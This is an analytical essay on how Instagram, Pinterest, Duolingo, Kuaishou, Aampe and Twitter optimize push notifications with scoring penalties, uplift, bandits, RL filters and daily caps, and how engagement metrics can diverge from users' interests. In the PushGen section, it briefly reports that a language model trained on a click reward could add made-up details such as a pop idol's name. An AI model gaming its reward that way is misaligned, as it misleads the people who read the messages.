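Suppose Instagram can notify you about another story from your friend Maya, which scores 0.80, or a reel from someone it hasn't notified you about lately, which scores 0.50. It has recently notified you about Maya and about stories. If the penalty weights are 0.4 for a repeated author and 0.25 for another story, her story's score falls to 0.80 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.36, below the reel's 0.50.

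A notification must also meet a minimum quality score. If the minimum is 0.55, the system would have sent Maya's story before the change, but now neither candidate qualifies and it sends nothing. Penalties can only lower scores, so they can't lead to more notifications when the system decides what to send unless Meta also lowers the minimum. Meta reports that the change significantly reduced daily notification volume and raised the click rate, but again gives no figures.

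The basic penalty does not depend on how many notifications someone has already received. Ten in an hour would incur no penalty if they were different enough from one another. Meta planned to strengthen the penalties as notifications accumulate or arrive close together, which would address volume directly. It also hoped to use large language models to detect messages with similar meanings and to reword notifications in more varied ways. Rewording might make notifications less tedious without reducing their frequency.

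### Useful news, or pressure on someone who was leaving

Uplift avoids notifying people who would visit anyway and selects those whose behaviour a notification would change most. HackerNoon's *Stop optimizing for clicks*, a 2026 argument for the method, calls these people the "persuadable middle" and compares them to the customers an advertiser would pay to reach. It also suggests that uplift helps identify who truly benefits from an interruption, but the formulas measure who comes back, not who benefits.

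The users most likely to be brought back by a notification may often be the ones who benefit most from it, because news is most useful to someone who wouldn't otherwise have heard it. Without a notification, a person who checks Instagram twice a month may miss a friend's story and be sorry, but an hourly user will see it anyway. Pinterest's results fit this view fairly well. Occasional visitors clicked more of the emails they got, and people who ignored email got less of it.

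Better content also seems to matter most to inactive users. *UniPinRec* (2026), a paper on Pinterest's newer recommendation model, reports that dormant users opened 1.72% more push notifications, about twice the increase among all users. Saves from notifications rose by 3.84%, so people were finding more Pins they wanted to keep. Pinterest also has an interest in bringing users back, and the paper calls notifications an important lever for "user reactivation".

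A company that wants visits has little reason to keep messaging people who never respond, so people who have really left get some protection. *Optimal notification*, a Pinterest patent filed in 2017 (Zhao, Weisfeld-Filson et al., 2021), describes lowering the score of very inactive users because they may no longer be interested. Facebook once stopped outside developers from notifying anyone who hadn't used their app for 28 days. According to Adweek's *Facebook adds more quality controls for app notifications*, Facebook had found that engagement dropped sharply after that point and that users became more likely to flag the app as spam.

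These notifications are less comfortable when they reach people who have started to leave. In a 2018 Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral, Sarah Frier described Facebook users who had cut back but were getting more and more prompts to return, sometimes several a day. Kuldeep Patil, who had deleted the app over worries about tracking, said he got at least two messages a day. Sometimes he clicked, scrolled until he felt uncomfortable, and closed the page. He guessed that those clicks were why he hadn't deleted his account. Rishi Gorantala, who had also deleted the app, got emails offering to help him log in whenever he stayed away for a few days, though he hadn't been trying to log in. Facebook replied that it was looking for ways to help people get into their accounts, especially when they might have missed notifications from friends.

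Frost, in *Facebook, You Needy Sonofabitch*, tells a similar story about a few days away from the site for work and a wedding. Facebook sent a string of emails, one of which mentioned four pokes, a kind of wordless greeting. Frost clicked and found that the pokes were five years old. These anecdotes don't show that Facebook was using uplift to choose whom to email, but they do show how recipients can experience a successful message. A system that counts visits would have credited the emails with bringing back both Patil and Frost, although neither man seems to have been glad he clicked.

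Low activity doesn't show why someone stays away. One person may have forgotten about Pinterest and be pleased to be reminded, another may be happy with two visits a month, and another may be trying to quit. If all three respond equally to an email, they have the same uplift. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the extra visit may come from a person's reflective or impulsive side.

Users who aren't notified because the expected uplift is too small may lose something too. In one example from the Pinterest patent, somebody re-posts an image that a user shared. The system may decide not to tell the user, because they are already highly active and the news wouldn't make them more so, even though they might well have liked to know. For a similar reason, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, keep some weight in Instagram's feed ranking on what viewers would do anyway,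 since a habitual liker's likes are real engagement.

Unsubscribes may reveal only some of the messages that put unwelcome pressure on people, because unsubscribing takes effort. *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of social media settings for teenagers, found that Instagram turns on many types of notification by default and makes users turn them off one by one. One participant reached the settings and changed nothing, explaining, "I usually don't touch it." The study did not consider the phone's own controls, which can silence an app completely. But someone who wants fewer notifications rather than none may put up with the extra ones, and a model that learns from opt-outs will not learn that they were unwelcome.

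Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, updated in March 2025, lists predictions of whether a person wants a notification and how likely they are to click, open the app or turn off push notifications. The signals it lists for wanting a notification include past clicks on that type and the time since the person was last active. These signals could help if Meta checks the predictions against what people say, but the description doesn't explain how Meta decides whether someone wanted a notification. When an audience member asked Zhao how the team at Pinterest measured success, he named click rate, daily and weekly users, and whether people deleted the app.

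On the published evidence, the favourable reading is probably right about many occasional visitors, since clicks and saves rose along with visits. It is least convincing for someone trying to use a site less. Messages should become rarer if that person ignores them all, because their uplift falls, but if they occasionally give in, each lapse is evidence that messages work on them, which favours sending more. The same would apply if a chatbot company used uplift to decide which lapsed users its chatbot should contact.

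## Duolingo: choosing the wording of a daily reminder with a bandit

Duolingo's bandit learned which reminder to send each learner, but not how many to send or when. Yancey and Settles (2020), both of Duolingo, describe it in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. Staff had written a pool of templates, such as "Time for [language]", and the bandit replaced software that picked one at random for each daily practice reminder.

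People at Duolingo decided how many notifications to send. In *How Duolingo reignited user growth*, former product chief Jorge Mazal recalls that his team could freely test wording, images and timing, but needed a strong justification and the chief executive's approval to send more notifications. The rule came from a story told by the head of Groupon, a discount site. Groupon had long sent one email a day, but when a test of a second raised its target metrics, it kept adding emails until some people got five a day and the emails stopped working. People who unsubscribe during such a test stay unsubscribed after it ends. The story is second-hand and has no figures, but because of it, Duolingo did not accept a short-term rise in visits as enough reason to send more reminders.

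Choosing when to send the reminder turned out to be simple. In a 2023 talk, *How to Make Learning as Addictive as Social Media*, Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, joked that millions of dollars of AI had found that the best time was 24 hours after the learner last used the app. He added that Duolingo stops sending reminders after seven days of inactivity.

### Templates that wear out or don't apply

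An ordinary bandit finds the best option and keeps using it. This works badly for reminders because a template becomes less effective when a learner sees it repeatedly. Some templates also suit only certain learners or certain days. One mentions a "streak wager", a bet on keeping up a run of daily practice, and makes no sense to someone who hasn't placed one. Others work only on Mondays.

Restricted templates are hard to score fairly. People who bet on their own streak tend to practise whatever message they get, so a template sent only to them will seem to work well. Yancey and Settles's method, the Recovering Difference Softmax algorithm, therefore compares each template with the alternatives for the same kind of learner. The score of template *a* is

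*s*ₐ = (*μ*ₐ⁺ − *μ*ₐ⁻) / *μ*ₐ⁻,

where *μ*ₐ⁺ is the share of reminders followed by a lesson when the software used the template, and *μ*ₐ⁻ is the share when it could have used the template but sent another.

Suppose learners with a wager practise 31.5% of the time after the wager template and 30% of the time after some other template. The wager template's score is 1.5/30, or 0.05. Suppose also that "Time for Italian", which anyone learning Italian can get, leads to a lesson 10.6% of the time, compared with 10% for the alternatives. Its score is 0.6/10, or 0.06, which is higher than the wager template's even though the wager template's success rate is about three times as high.

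To deal with repetition, the algorithm subtracts a penalty that fades with time:

*s*ₐ* = *s*ₐ − *γ* × 0.5^(*d*/*h*).

Here *d* is the number of days since the learner last got the template, *γ* is the penalty immediately after sending, and *h* is the number of days the penalty takes to halve. The template "recovers" as the penalty shrinks. Duolingo took the shape of this curve from its model of how learners forget words.

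The algorithm then picks at random, favouring higher scores. It uses a formula called a softmax, in which the chance of sending template *a* is

e^(*s*ₐ*/*τ*) ÷ the sum of e^(*s**/*τ*) over all the templates the learner is eligible for.

The software almost always picks the top template when *τ* is small, and picks almost evenly among the templates when it is large. Some randomness is useful because the software has to keep trying weaker templates to notice if they improve.

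Take a learner with a wager, and let *γ* be 0.04, *h* five days and *τ* 0.01. All the numbers are invented:

| Template | Score | Last sent | Penalty | Adjusted score | Chance of being sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time for Italian" | 0.06 | 5 days ago | 0.02 | 0.04 | 24% |
| Streak wager | 0.05 | Never | 0 | 0.05 | 67% |
| "Duo misses you" | 0.04 | 10 days ago | 0.01 | 0.03 | 9% |

"Time for Italian" has the best score but was sent too recently, so the wager template is now the most likely to be sent. If the learner had no wager, the software would leave that template out of the sum, and the chances would be 73% for "Time for Italian" and 27% for "Duo misses you", the reminder from Duolingo's owl mascot.

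### The data and the test

The data Duolingo released with the paper cover 200 million reminders sent over 35 days. They record which template each learner got and whether the learner completed a lesson within two hours. The old software chose templates at random, so learners who got a template were much like those who could have got it but didn't, which made the log unusually informative. The best wording varied by course. "Time for [language]" did very well with people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English.

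In the A/B test, the control group kept getting randomly chosen templates from those that applied to them. This was a strong baseline because Duolingo had already removed the weak templates through years of earlier tests. The bandit raised daily active users by 0.5% and new-user retention by about 2%. New users were people who had created their accounts less than 48 hours before their first reminder in the test. Retention measured how many of the new users who opened the app on one day also opened it a set number of days later.

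The bandit produced these gains by changing only the reminder's wording, so companies may be able to get some of the benefit they seek from extra notifications by improving the ones they already send.

### What a completed lesson can't show

The reward depends only on whether a lesson follows. A template that makes people feel guilty scores the same as one that encourages them if both lead to the same number of lessons, and it scores higher if it leads to slightly more.

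This possibility is real at Duolingo. In its account of the bandit, the company supposes that most people have swiped away a reminder and felt a bit guilty. A university newspaper column, Cursor's *Guilt-tripped by an owl*, complains that the company ran A/B tests on how best to use a picture of its crying mascot to bring users back. When Duolingo is about to give up on an inactive learner, it sends a message that reads, "These reminders don't seem to be working. We'll stop sending them for now." Von Ahn, who calls such messages passive-aggressive, reports that people then come back because they feel the owl has given up on them. The message is also true, and telling people that the reminders will stop is considerate, even though it can also put emotional pressure on them.

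The bandit's reward also misses most of the practice lost when a reminder drives someone to turn reminders off. The software records one missed lesson, and then the learner no longer appears in the data. Suppose that for every 1,000 learners, a guilt-inducing template produces six more lessons than a neutral one but makes two more people turn reminders off. If each of those two would have practised on three more days a month with reminders, the loss cancels the gain within a month and keeps growing. The bandit would still choose the guilt-inducing template more often. A test that tracked daily users could detect the loss, but only if it ran long enough.

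The bandit also could not detect that a learner would be better off without a reminder, because every option was a reminder. The scores only compare templates with one another, so if every template discouraged a learner, the software would still pick one, most often the least discouraging.

A completed lesson is also an imperfect sign of learning. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, Settles and two colleagues acknowledge that the company often had to trade learning against engagement when it adjusted lesson difficulty. One reader commented that he had used the app daily for over 2,000 days and hated its game-like features, but still did five minutes a day to keep his streak. Each of those sessions could have counted as a success for a reminder.

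But Duolingo has a better defence than most platforms. People generally install the app because they want to learn a language, which takes regular practice, and von Ahn argues that they want reminders to do it. In *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, Boykis (2022), a machine-learning engineer who was learning Italian, makes the case as a user. One frequent message made her feel "super guilty every time", but Duolingo's notifications were among the few she left on. After a month away she had forgotten basic grammar, and she concluded that she and the company both wanted the app to keep bothering her. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, such a reminder helps a person's reflective side against the impulsive side that would rather skip practice.

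Many users also find the messages funny. The Sun Malaysia collected posts from people who compared the app to a clingy ex and shared reminders such as "You came back just to ghost me again?" Most of them thought the drama was part of the charm. But people who post screenshots for fun are probably more amused than the average learner, and anyone really upset may have deleted the app.

The defence justifies the reminder better than it justifies the wording. Someone who has decided to practise every day has good reason to accept a daily nudge, but may still prefer a neutral message to a guilt-inducing one, even if the neutral one works slightly less often. Duolingo could ask learners which tone they want. Guilt is harder to defend when it doesn't serve any of the user's goals. For example, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) reports that companion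 apps made guilt-inducing appeals to people who were saying goodbye.

### When a language model writes the message

Duolingo's bandit could choose only from templates that staff had written and tested. A language model can write a new message for every item, so an optimizer could try far more messages. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Kuaishou, where human writers can produce only a few thousand notifications a day.

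One model describes a video in words. A language model then writes several notifications about the video in different styles, such as suspenseful, emotional or practical. A third model compares two of these notifications and predicts which will get the higher click rate. The engineers trained this third model by sending different notifications about the same video to a small share of users, and its predictions are right about 74% of the time.

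In a test lasting several days, the new texts raised the click rate by 14.08% compared with the messages they replaced, which a much larger language model had written. The number of daily active users rose by only 0.067%, so nearly all of the extra clicks must have come from people who would have used the app that day anyway, or from too small a share of its traffic to matter much. The paper doesn't report how many people turned notifications off.

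The engineers trained the writing model only on past notifications that drew few hostile reactions and did not lead too many people to abandon the video quickly, which should exclude some clickbait. But the model that makes the final choice learned only from clicks.

Bie and colleagues also explored training the writing model with reinforcement learning, using the click predictor as the reward, but decided against it for now. Mentioning a pop idol or a specific number attracts clicks, so the model can learn to add such details whether or not they are in the video. With the same faulty reward, a bandit can only overuse a bad template that somebody wrote, while a language model can write something worse than any existing template.

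Agrawal (2026), in *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, argues that companies have worked hard on whom to notify, when and about what, but have neglected the wording. Agrawal is an independent researcher, and the paper is a survey of 28 sources rather than an experiment. One of its examples compares the template "Order your favorite pizza now" with a message written by a language model, which mentions the rain, that the user's usual restaurant is still open, and a new special. The clearest evidence it cites is from the delivery company DoorDash, which changed only the wording, not the recommended item, and saw engagement rise by 1.8%.

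Agrawal's survey treats persuasion as a risk as well as a benefit. A high click rate can come from manipulation, such as a message saying that only one item is left when the warehouse is full. The survey recommends that software check each claim before sending and that companies keep their limits on opt-outs and complaints fixed, even if loosening them would bring more clicks. It also recommends checking whether the reward model exploits groups who are more easily swayed by urgency. Duolingo's reward included none of these safeguards, though the company's staff could read every template.

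The survey's figures are not entirely reliable. It says Duolingo's bandit chose when to send reminders, when in fact it chose their wording, and it presents PushGen's 14% as a gain over static templates. It also says PushGen kept engagement 18% higher after four weeks, a result that Bie and colleagues don't report.

### Letting the software choose tone, timing and frequency

Aampe, a company that sells messaging software, extends the bandit beyond wording in an approach it calls agentic messaging. A software agent for each user chooses the tone, greeting, offer, channel, time and frequency of messages, then finds the closest match among the messages marketers have approved. The agents select from human-written parts, but the company's researchers propose using language models to write new text in the future.

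*Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (Abboud, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that totals a user's actions before and after a message, giving more weight to those that tend to lead to a purchase or other goal. It then takes the change in that total and subtracts the change among similar users who got no message. If one user's total rises from 4 to 7 while similar users go from 4 to 6, the agent credits the message with 1, not 3. This is closer to uplift than Duolingo's score because it compares sending a message with sending nothing. The agent chooses among options by Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible effects for each option, draws a random value from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. Options with little data have wide ranges, so they sometimes win and get tried.

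Aampe has published three large trials, all written entirely by its own employees. The first ran for three weeks on 6.4 million users of a ride and food delivery app. The share of people who used each of the four features it promoted rose by 0.07 to 0.48 percentage points. But the agents' push notifications were sent in addition to the messages everyone already received, so the gain could have come from better messages or just from more of them.

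Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, followed 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app for 11 months. During the first four months, while marketers were supplying new material, the number of days on which people opened the app from a push notification rose by 65.3%, and days with a purchase or similar action rose by 0.3%. These percentages have different bases, since people can buy without tapping a notification, but the contrast suggests that the agents were much better at getting taps than purchases. In the other seven months, when the agents worked alone, the increase in opens was still 57%, while the gain in purchases was 0.2%, too small to distinguish from zero. The paper does not report how many messages either group got or how many people unsubscribed, so readers can't tell whether the extra opens required more interruptions.

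The third trial best supports the idea that optimization can reduce annoyance. In *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, Jeunen and Wheeler (2025) split 6.4 million users of a tax-filing app equally between the agents and the marketing team's existing rules for two months. The agents' messages led to 21% fewer email unsubscribes than the rule-based ones, after adjusting for how many messages people saw. Jeunen and Wheeler describe the agents' goal as getting people to file sooner and mention no penalty for unsubscribes, so the improvement seems to have been a by-product of better choices. Under the old rules, unsubscribes jumped whenever a campaign sent a burst of messages.

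The trial leaves the agents' effect on message volume unclear. Jeunen and Wheeler write that message frequency was stable and that lower volume did not cause the fall in unsubscribes, but they also credit the agents with "fewer total interventions" and give no counts. If unsubscribes per message fell by 21%, a sender could send about 27% more messages before total unsubscribes returned to their old level. The trial measured unsubscribes only for email, though the agents could also use push and in-app messages, and users weren't asked how many reminders they wanted.

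People who got the agents' messages filed earlier than the other group, but the messages didn't change how many people had filed by the deadline. Many of them may have been glad to finish early, and the company also benefited because it had fewer returns to handle in the last week.

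## Twitter: what a policy sends when it is judged on opens and daily visits

Unlike Duolingo's bandit, Twitter's notification software could send nothing. At regular intervals it searched for tweets that might interest each user, ranked them and picked the best one. A filter then either sent that tweet as a push notification or held it back. O'Brien and colleagues at Twitter tested several versions of this filter on live users, and the version that did best on daily visits had the lowest open rate.

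Daily visits mattered a great deal to Twitter, now called X. In a letter to shareholders, Twitter (2022) reported an average of 217 million daily users on versions of the service that could earn money, and a goal of at least 315 million by the end of 2023. Advertising brought in $1.41 billion of its $1.57 billion revenue in the last quarter of 2021.

### Why the next open always favours sending

Suppose a company judges its filter only on whether the user opens the current message. If the user would open it with probability *p* once it is sent, sending it has an expected reward of *p* opens. Not sending it earns nothing, because the user can't open a message they never received. There is always some chance that a user will open a message, so *p* is above zero and sending always has the higher expected reward.

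Better predictions don't change this. Even if the predicted chance that a user will open a message is only one in a thousand, it is still more than zero, so the filter sends the message unless another rule blocks it.

The proof that the myopic policy always sends depends on the reward counting only opens, since a message that isn't sent can't be opened. With a volume penalty like LinkedIn's, even a policy that ignores the future will withhold the messages least likely to be opened. The proof would also fail if the reward were uplift in visits, because uplift can be zero.

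Counting future opens changes the result only if the policy also estimates how much an unwanted message reduces them. If today's message had no effect on later opens, they would be the same whether or not the filter sent it, and sending would still score higher by *p*.

### Estimating the harm from an ignored message

O'Brien and colleagues looked for this harm in Twitter's records of which notifications people had opened. LinkedIn's Yuan and colleagues worked on the same problem at about the same time, but trained their policy without building a separate model of user behavior.

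The Twitter engineers used the first half of each person's history to calculate their usual open rate, and the second half to see how that rate varied with their streak. A streak is the number of notifications in a row that the person has opened. If they have been ignoring notifications, the streak is the number ignored in a row, written as a negative. Someone who has opened their last three notifications has a streak of 3. If they ignore the next one, their streak becomes −1, not 2.

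For each of six types of user, the engineers compared the number of opens at each streak with the number expected from those users' usual open rates. For example, if 100 opens were expected among users with a streak of 3 and Twitter recorded 150, the streak would multiply the chance of an open by 1.5. In the real data, all six types opened more than usual after a run of opens and less than usual after a run of ignored messages.

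This pattern doesn't prove that ignoring one message makes people more likely to ignore the next. Someone who ignores notifications on weekdays and opens them at weekends will have streaks of both kinds even if no notification affects another. The old filters had followed fixed rules and made no random choices, so the log couldn't show how much of the pattern was causal. The engineers therefore assumed that a fraction *κ* of it was, and shrank the multiplier *f* accordingly:

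*f*(*κ*) = 1 + *κ*(*f* − 1).

With *f* at 1.5 and *κ* at 0.2, the multiplier becomes 1.1. If *κ* is 0, notifications don't affect one another and the policy sends everything. A larger *κ* generally makes the policy more cautious, because each ignored message counts as more harmful. The engineers chose values of *κ* to try on live users, so it was both a guess about human behaviour and a way to set how cautious the policy was.

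To decide about a message, the policy compares the opens it expects from sending with those it expects from silence, giving later opens less weight. Let *V*₊ be the value of future opens if the user opens this message, *V*₋ their value if the user ignores it, and *V*₀ their value if the policy sends nothing. If *P* is the chance of an open, adjusted for the streak, then

value of sending = *P*(1 + *V*₊) + (1 − *P*)*V*₋,

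value of silence = *V*₀.

Each *V* depends on what the policy will do with later messages, which depends in turn on later values. The engineers solved this by working backwards from a distant point at which they set the future value to zero. The equation that links each value to the next is called a Bellman equation. Rearranging the comparison above shows that sending is better when

*P* > (*V*₀ − *V*₋) / (1 + *V*₊ − *V*₋).

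Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predicted number of future opens is 2.00 if the policy sends nothing, 2.10 if it sends a message that the user opens, and 1.96 if the user ignores the message. Compared with sending nothing, an opened message adds 1 open now and 0.10 later, while an ignored one subtracts 0.04. The policy therefore sends a message when the chance of an open is above 0.04/1.14, or about 3.5%. At a 5% chance, sending yields 0.05 × 3.10 + 0.95 × 1.96 = 2.017 expected opens, slightly more than 2.00, so the policy sends the message. At a 3% chance, sending yields only 1.994, so it sends nothing.

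The engineers calculated a threshold for every combination of user type and streak and stored the thresholds in a table, so each live decision required only a lookup. The thresholds make sense only if users open 5% of the messages predicted to have a 5% chance of being opened, so the engineers also corrected the predictions every day using the previous 24 hours of data.

In the model, an annoyed user opens fewer notifications but never turns them off. Time without notifications doesn't change a streak of ignored ones either, so a user who has ignored five in a row is no more receptive after a month without any than after an hour. LinkedIn's survival model, in contrast, assumes that a notification adds more the longer it has been since the last one. Twitter's policy can hold back a notification that the user will probably ignore, but it can't learn that a break would benefit the user.

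### The 33-day test

The engineers kept each user in the test on the same policy for 33 days, in case an early gain later reversed. They compared the RL filter with no filter and with Twitter's existing heuristic, which sent a message if its predicted chance of being opened passed a threshold. Engineers had set the threshold for each user type through a series of A/B tests. These tests took so much work that engineers rarely repeated them, even when other software changes might have made the thresholds outdated.

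Twitter also limited how many notifications a user could get in a day. The engineers raised this limit by one or two for some groups. They reasoned that someone following a breaking story may want many notifications that day and few on others, and that a good filter should be able to distinguish those days.

All changes below are relative to the heuristic. The total opens column is calculated from the number of notifications sent and the open rate.

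| Policy | Daily limit | Notifications sent | Open rate | Total opens | Daily active users | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Unchanged | +16.78% | −11.97% | +2.8% | +0.41% | +0.08% |
| No filter | +1 | +22.10% | −14.40% | +4.5% | +0.46% | 0.00% |
| No filter | +2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +5.6% | +0.50% | −0.08% |
| RL, *κ* = 0.2 | +2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +1.7% | +0.20% | +0.09% |
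| RL, *κ* = 0.4 | Unchanged | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.5% | −0.34% | +0.10% |
| RL, *κ* = 0.6 | +1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | +0.2% | −0.22% | +0.08% |

With *κ* at 0.2, the RL filter brought in more daily users than the heuristic while sending fewer notifications, even though it was allowed to send two more a day. Optimizing for engagement again reduced volume.

Removing the filter raised volume by only 17% to 25% because the daily limit still applied. Without that limit, the software would have sent every user a notification each time it found a candidate, so these figures understate how much a policy that is judged only on the next open would send.

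Users showed little interest in most of the extra messages. The unfiltered group with the highest limit got 25% more notifications than the heuristic sent but opened only 5.6% more, so they opened the extra ones roughly a fifth as often as the heuristic's. The extra messages brought particularly few opens among the least active users, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that such messages could drive those users away.

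### The best policy depends on the metric

A company that wanted the highest open rate would choose the RL filter with *κ* at 0.6. To get the most daily users, it would instead remove the filter and allow two extra messages a day, which would mean sending 43% more notifications.

O'Brien and colleagues favour the RL filter with *κ* at 0.2 because it improved on the heuristic in every column, although its gain in reachability was too small to distinguish from chance. But the unfiltered groups all had more daily users. At the same daily limit, the RL filter sent about 25% fewer notifications than no filter and had 0.3% fewer daily users. Twitter reported 217 million daily users, so 0.3% would be about 650,000 people. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from LinkedIn, describes even smaller gains as a significant business impact. Anyone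 at Twitter who looked only at daily users would therefore have had a good argument for removing the filter.

The test can't show which value of *κ* is best, because the engineers changed the daily limit along with it. The filter with *κ* at 0.4 lost more daily users than the one with *κ* at 0.6, even though a lower *κ* represents less assumed harm from ignored messages. Its lower daily limit is the likely reason.

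The unfiltered groups also produced more opens in total than any of the RL groups, even though the RL policy was meant to maximize opens. Perhaps the harm from extra notifications takes more than 33 days to appear, as the year-long Facebook experiment that exde601e quotes would suggest. Or perhaps the model overestimated the harm, in which case sending more notifications was the right choice by Twitter's own objective, whether or not users would have liked it.

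*Is now a good time?*, a conference poster by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues about the same experiment, also reports that the RL filter had not worked well for two of the six user types. The engineers therefore tuned the test to focus on the types for which it had. This version sent 17.95% more notifications than the heuristic and had a 13.22% lower open rate, but the poster presents it as a significant improvement because daily users rose by 2.3%.

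That 2.3% is hard to believe. No other policy gained more than 0.50%, and the tuned filter's figures imply fewer total opens than in any of the unfiltered groups. It may be a misprint for 0.23%, which would mean the tuning added almost no daily users while sending 25% more notifications. Whichever figure is correct, this RL policy sent more notifications than the rule it was compared with, and its designers considered it their best.

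### Why rare opt-outs are weak evidence

None of the differences in reachability was statistically significant. In the unfiltered groups, reachability fell as the daily limit rose, as it would if extra messages led people to turn notifications off. But so few people change this setting in a month that the pattern could be chance.

Detecting a change in how often a rare event happens takes a very large test. Suppose 0.5% of users normally turn notifications off during a test, and a new policy raises that to 0.55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about 330,000 users in each group. If opt-outs were ten times as common, it could detect the same relative increase with about 31,000 users in each group.

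Small losses can still matter, because people who turn notifications off tend to leave them off. If a policy really did lose an extra 0.08% of reachable users every month, it would lose about 1% in a year. A month-long test would count all the policy's extra visits but could easily miss the extra opt-outs.

A company can guard against this by requiring evidence that a policy is safe, instead of accepting a lack of evidence that it is harmful. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify does this. For each guardrail metric, the company sets the largest decline it will tolerate, and a change passes only if the data rule out a bigger one. Suppose a test estimates that reachability fell by 0.08%, but the true effect could be anything from a loss of 0.25% to a gain of 0.09%. The fall isn't statistically significant,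 so a company that looks only for significant harm would approve the policy. With a tolerance of 0.1%, Spotify's method would reject it, because the loss could be as large as 0.25%.

Very large platforms can measure opt-outs more precisely. Douyin has over a billion users, and Zhang and colleagues report that their system cut the rate at which people disabled notifications by 1.91%.

But even a perfect count of opt-outs would miss people who are annoyed and do nothing about it. *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016) notes that phone users rarely change their notification settings. Yet after a day without notifications, more than half of the study's participants reduced the number they received. Presumably many had been getting more than they wanted for some time, though their settings didn't show it.

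People are just as reluctant to complain about recommendations. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that 60% of a video platform's users reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw. It suggests that one reason is the number of steps reporting takes. A low complaint rate may therefore reflect how inconvenient it is to complain as much as how satisfied users are.

### A daily limit for each user

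A separate system set the limit that restrained Twitter's unfiltered groups. Biyani and Ragain (2022) explain on Twitter's engineering blog that the company used to give everyone the same daily limit, which it chose by balancing daily users against reachability across the whole platform. The newer system personalizes the limit.

For people who use Twitter often, neural networks predict how they would respond to each possible limit *c*. The software then picks the limit with the highest utility:

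*U*(*c*) = expected number of logins + *α* × probability of staying reachable.

The engineers trained these networks on two months of behaviour, because someone may respond eagerly to a high limit at first and then stop noticing the notifications. Even two months is too short to capture all the logins that Twitter loses when a person opts out, so the engineers also counted reachability at the end of the period as a sign of future logins. The weight *α* sets how many logins reachability counts for.

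Suppose the networks make these predictions for one user over two months:

| Daily limit | Expected logins | Chance of staying reachable | Utility if *α* = 0 | Utility if *α* = 10 | Utility if *α* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0 | 98% | 30.0 | 39.8 | **69.2** |
| 4 | 30.6 | 96% | 30.6 | **40.2** | 69.0 |
| 8 | 30.9 | 92% | **30.9** | 40.1 | 67.7 |

With the same preferences, this user gets up to eight notifications a day if Twitter cares only about logins during the two months, up to four if keeping them reachable is worth ten logins, and up to two if it is worth forty.

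People who rarely use Twitter leave too little data for individual predictions, so the system puts them into groups. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers which of several unobserved states a person is in from a sequence of observations. Here, each observation is whether the person stayed away that day, logged in without opening a notification, or opened one. The engineers tested a range of limits live on each group and kept those that did well on both logins and reachability. When someone's habits change enough to move them into another group, their limit changes too.

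Together, the two methods raised daily active users by 0.62% on iPhones and 0.39% on Android phones, with what Biyani and Ragain call "insignificant reachability loss". The post doesn't give the size of the loss, so "insignificant" could mean that it was small or only that the test couldn't distinguish it from zero. The post also doesn't give the number of notifications sent. Volume rose slightly when LinkedIn personalized its daily caps, but Twitter's could have risen or fallen.

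The utility formula contains only logins and permission to send, so it doesn't support the post's conclusion that the system gives people "the optimal amount of notifications for their needs". If the engineers set *α* according to the future logins that a reachable user brings, an opt-out matters only because it reduces future visits, as in Pinterest's model.

### The cost that the policy doesn't count

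The RL filter and the daily limit both count harm to users only when it leads to fewer opens, fewer logins or an opt-out. But an interruption uses up a user's attention even if they behave exactly the same afterwards.

In the invented example, an open was worth 1 plus 0.10 in future opens, an ignored message cost 0.04, and the platform sent any message with more than a 3.5% chance of an open. Suppose each notification also costs the user 0.03 in attention, in the same units, whether they open it or not. This covers only the part of the harm that never affects later opens, since the 0.04 already includes the rest. A message is now worth sending, from the user's point of view, when

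1.10*p* − 0.04(1 − *p*) − 0.03 > 0,

which means that *p* must be above 0.07/1.14, or about 0.061.

| What counts | Sends when *p* is above | Value of a message with *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The next open | 0 | +0.050 |
| Present and future opens | 0.035 | +0.017 |
| Present and future opens, minus attention | 0.061 | −0.013 |

A message with a 5% chance of being opened is above the platform's threshold for sending but below the user's. The platform gains from sending it and the user loses, even though the platform has correctly predicted every future open.

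Planning ahead raises the threshold from 0 to 0.035, which closes more than half of the gap in this example. Planning even further ahead closes the rest only if the demand on people's attention eventually makes them open fewer messages. For the platform to reach the user's threshold without a separate penalty for taking up attention, each ignored message would have to reduce future opens by about 0.072, rather than 0.04.

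The example assumes that an open is worth as much to the user as to the platform. If opens were worth twice as much to the user, the user's threshold would fall to 0.048 and they would want the message after all. Users can also benefit from messages they don't open. If reading a headline on the lock screen were worth 0.05, that would more than make up for the attention the message takes, and the user's threshold would be about 0.018. The platform would then be sending too few notifications, because it would count every headline read on the lock screen as an ignored message.

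More detailed records would help only partly, because a dismissal doesn't show whether the message was unwelcome. X's *Notifications Recommendations*, an undated description of its current system, lists dismissals, dislikes and disabled notifications among the feedback X collects. The system ranks posts by how likely the user is to click and engage with them, and heavily penalizes posts likely to attract dislikes or abuse reports. X may also use recent engagement to decide when to send someone fewer recommendations.

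If Twitter subtracted 0.03 for every notification, its threshold for sending one would match the user's. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of penalty for AI agents, but Twitter couldn't have worked it out from its log of opens. Two people who open and ignore the same messages have identical records in that log, even if one barely notices the interruptions and the other loses their train of thought every time.

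## Douyin: a notification system that schedules its own next decision

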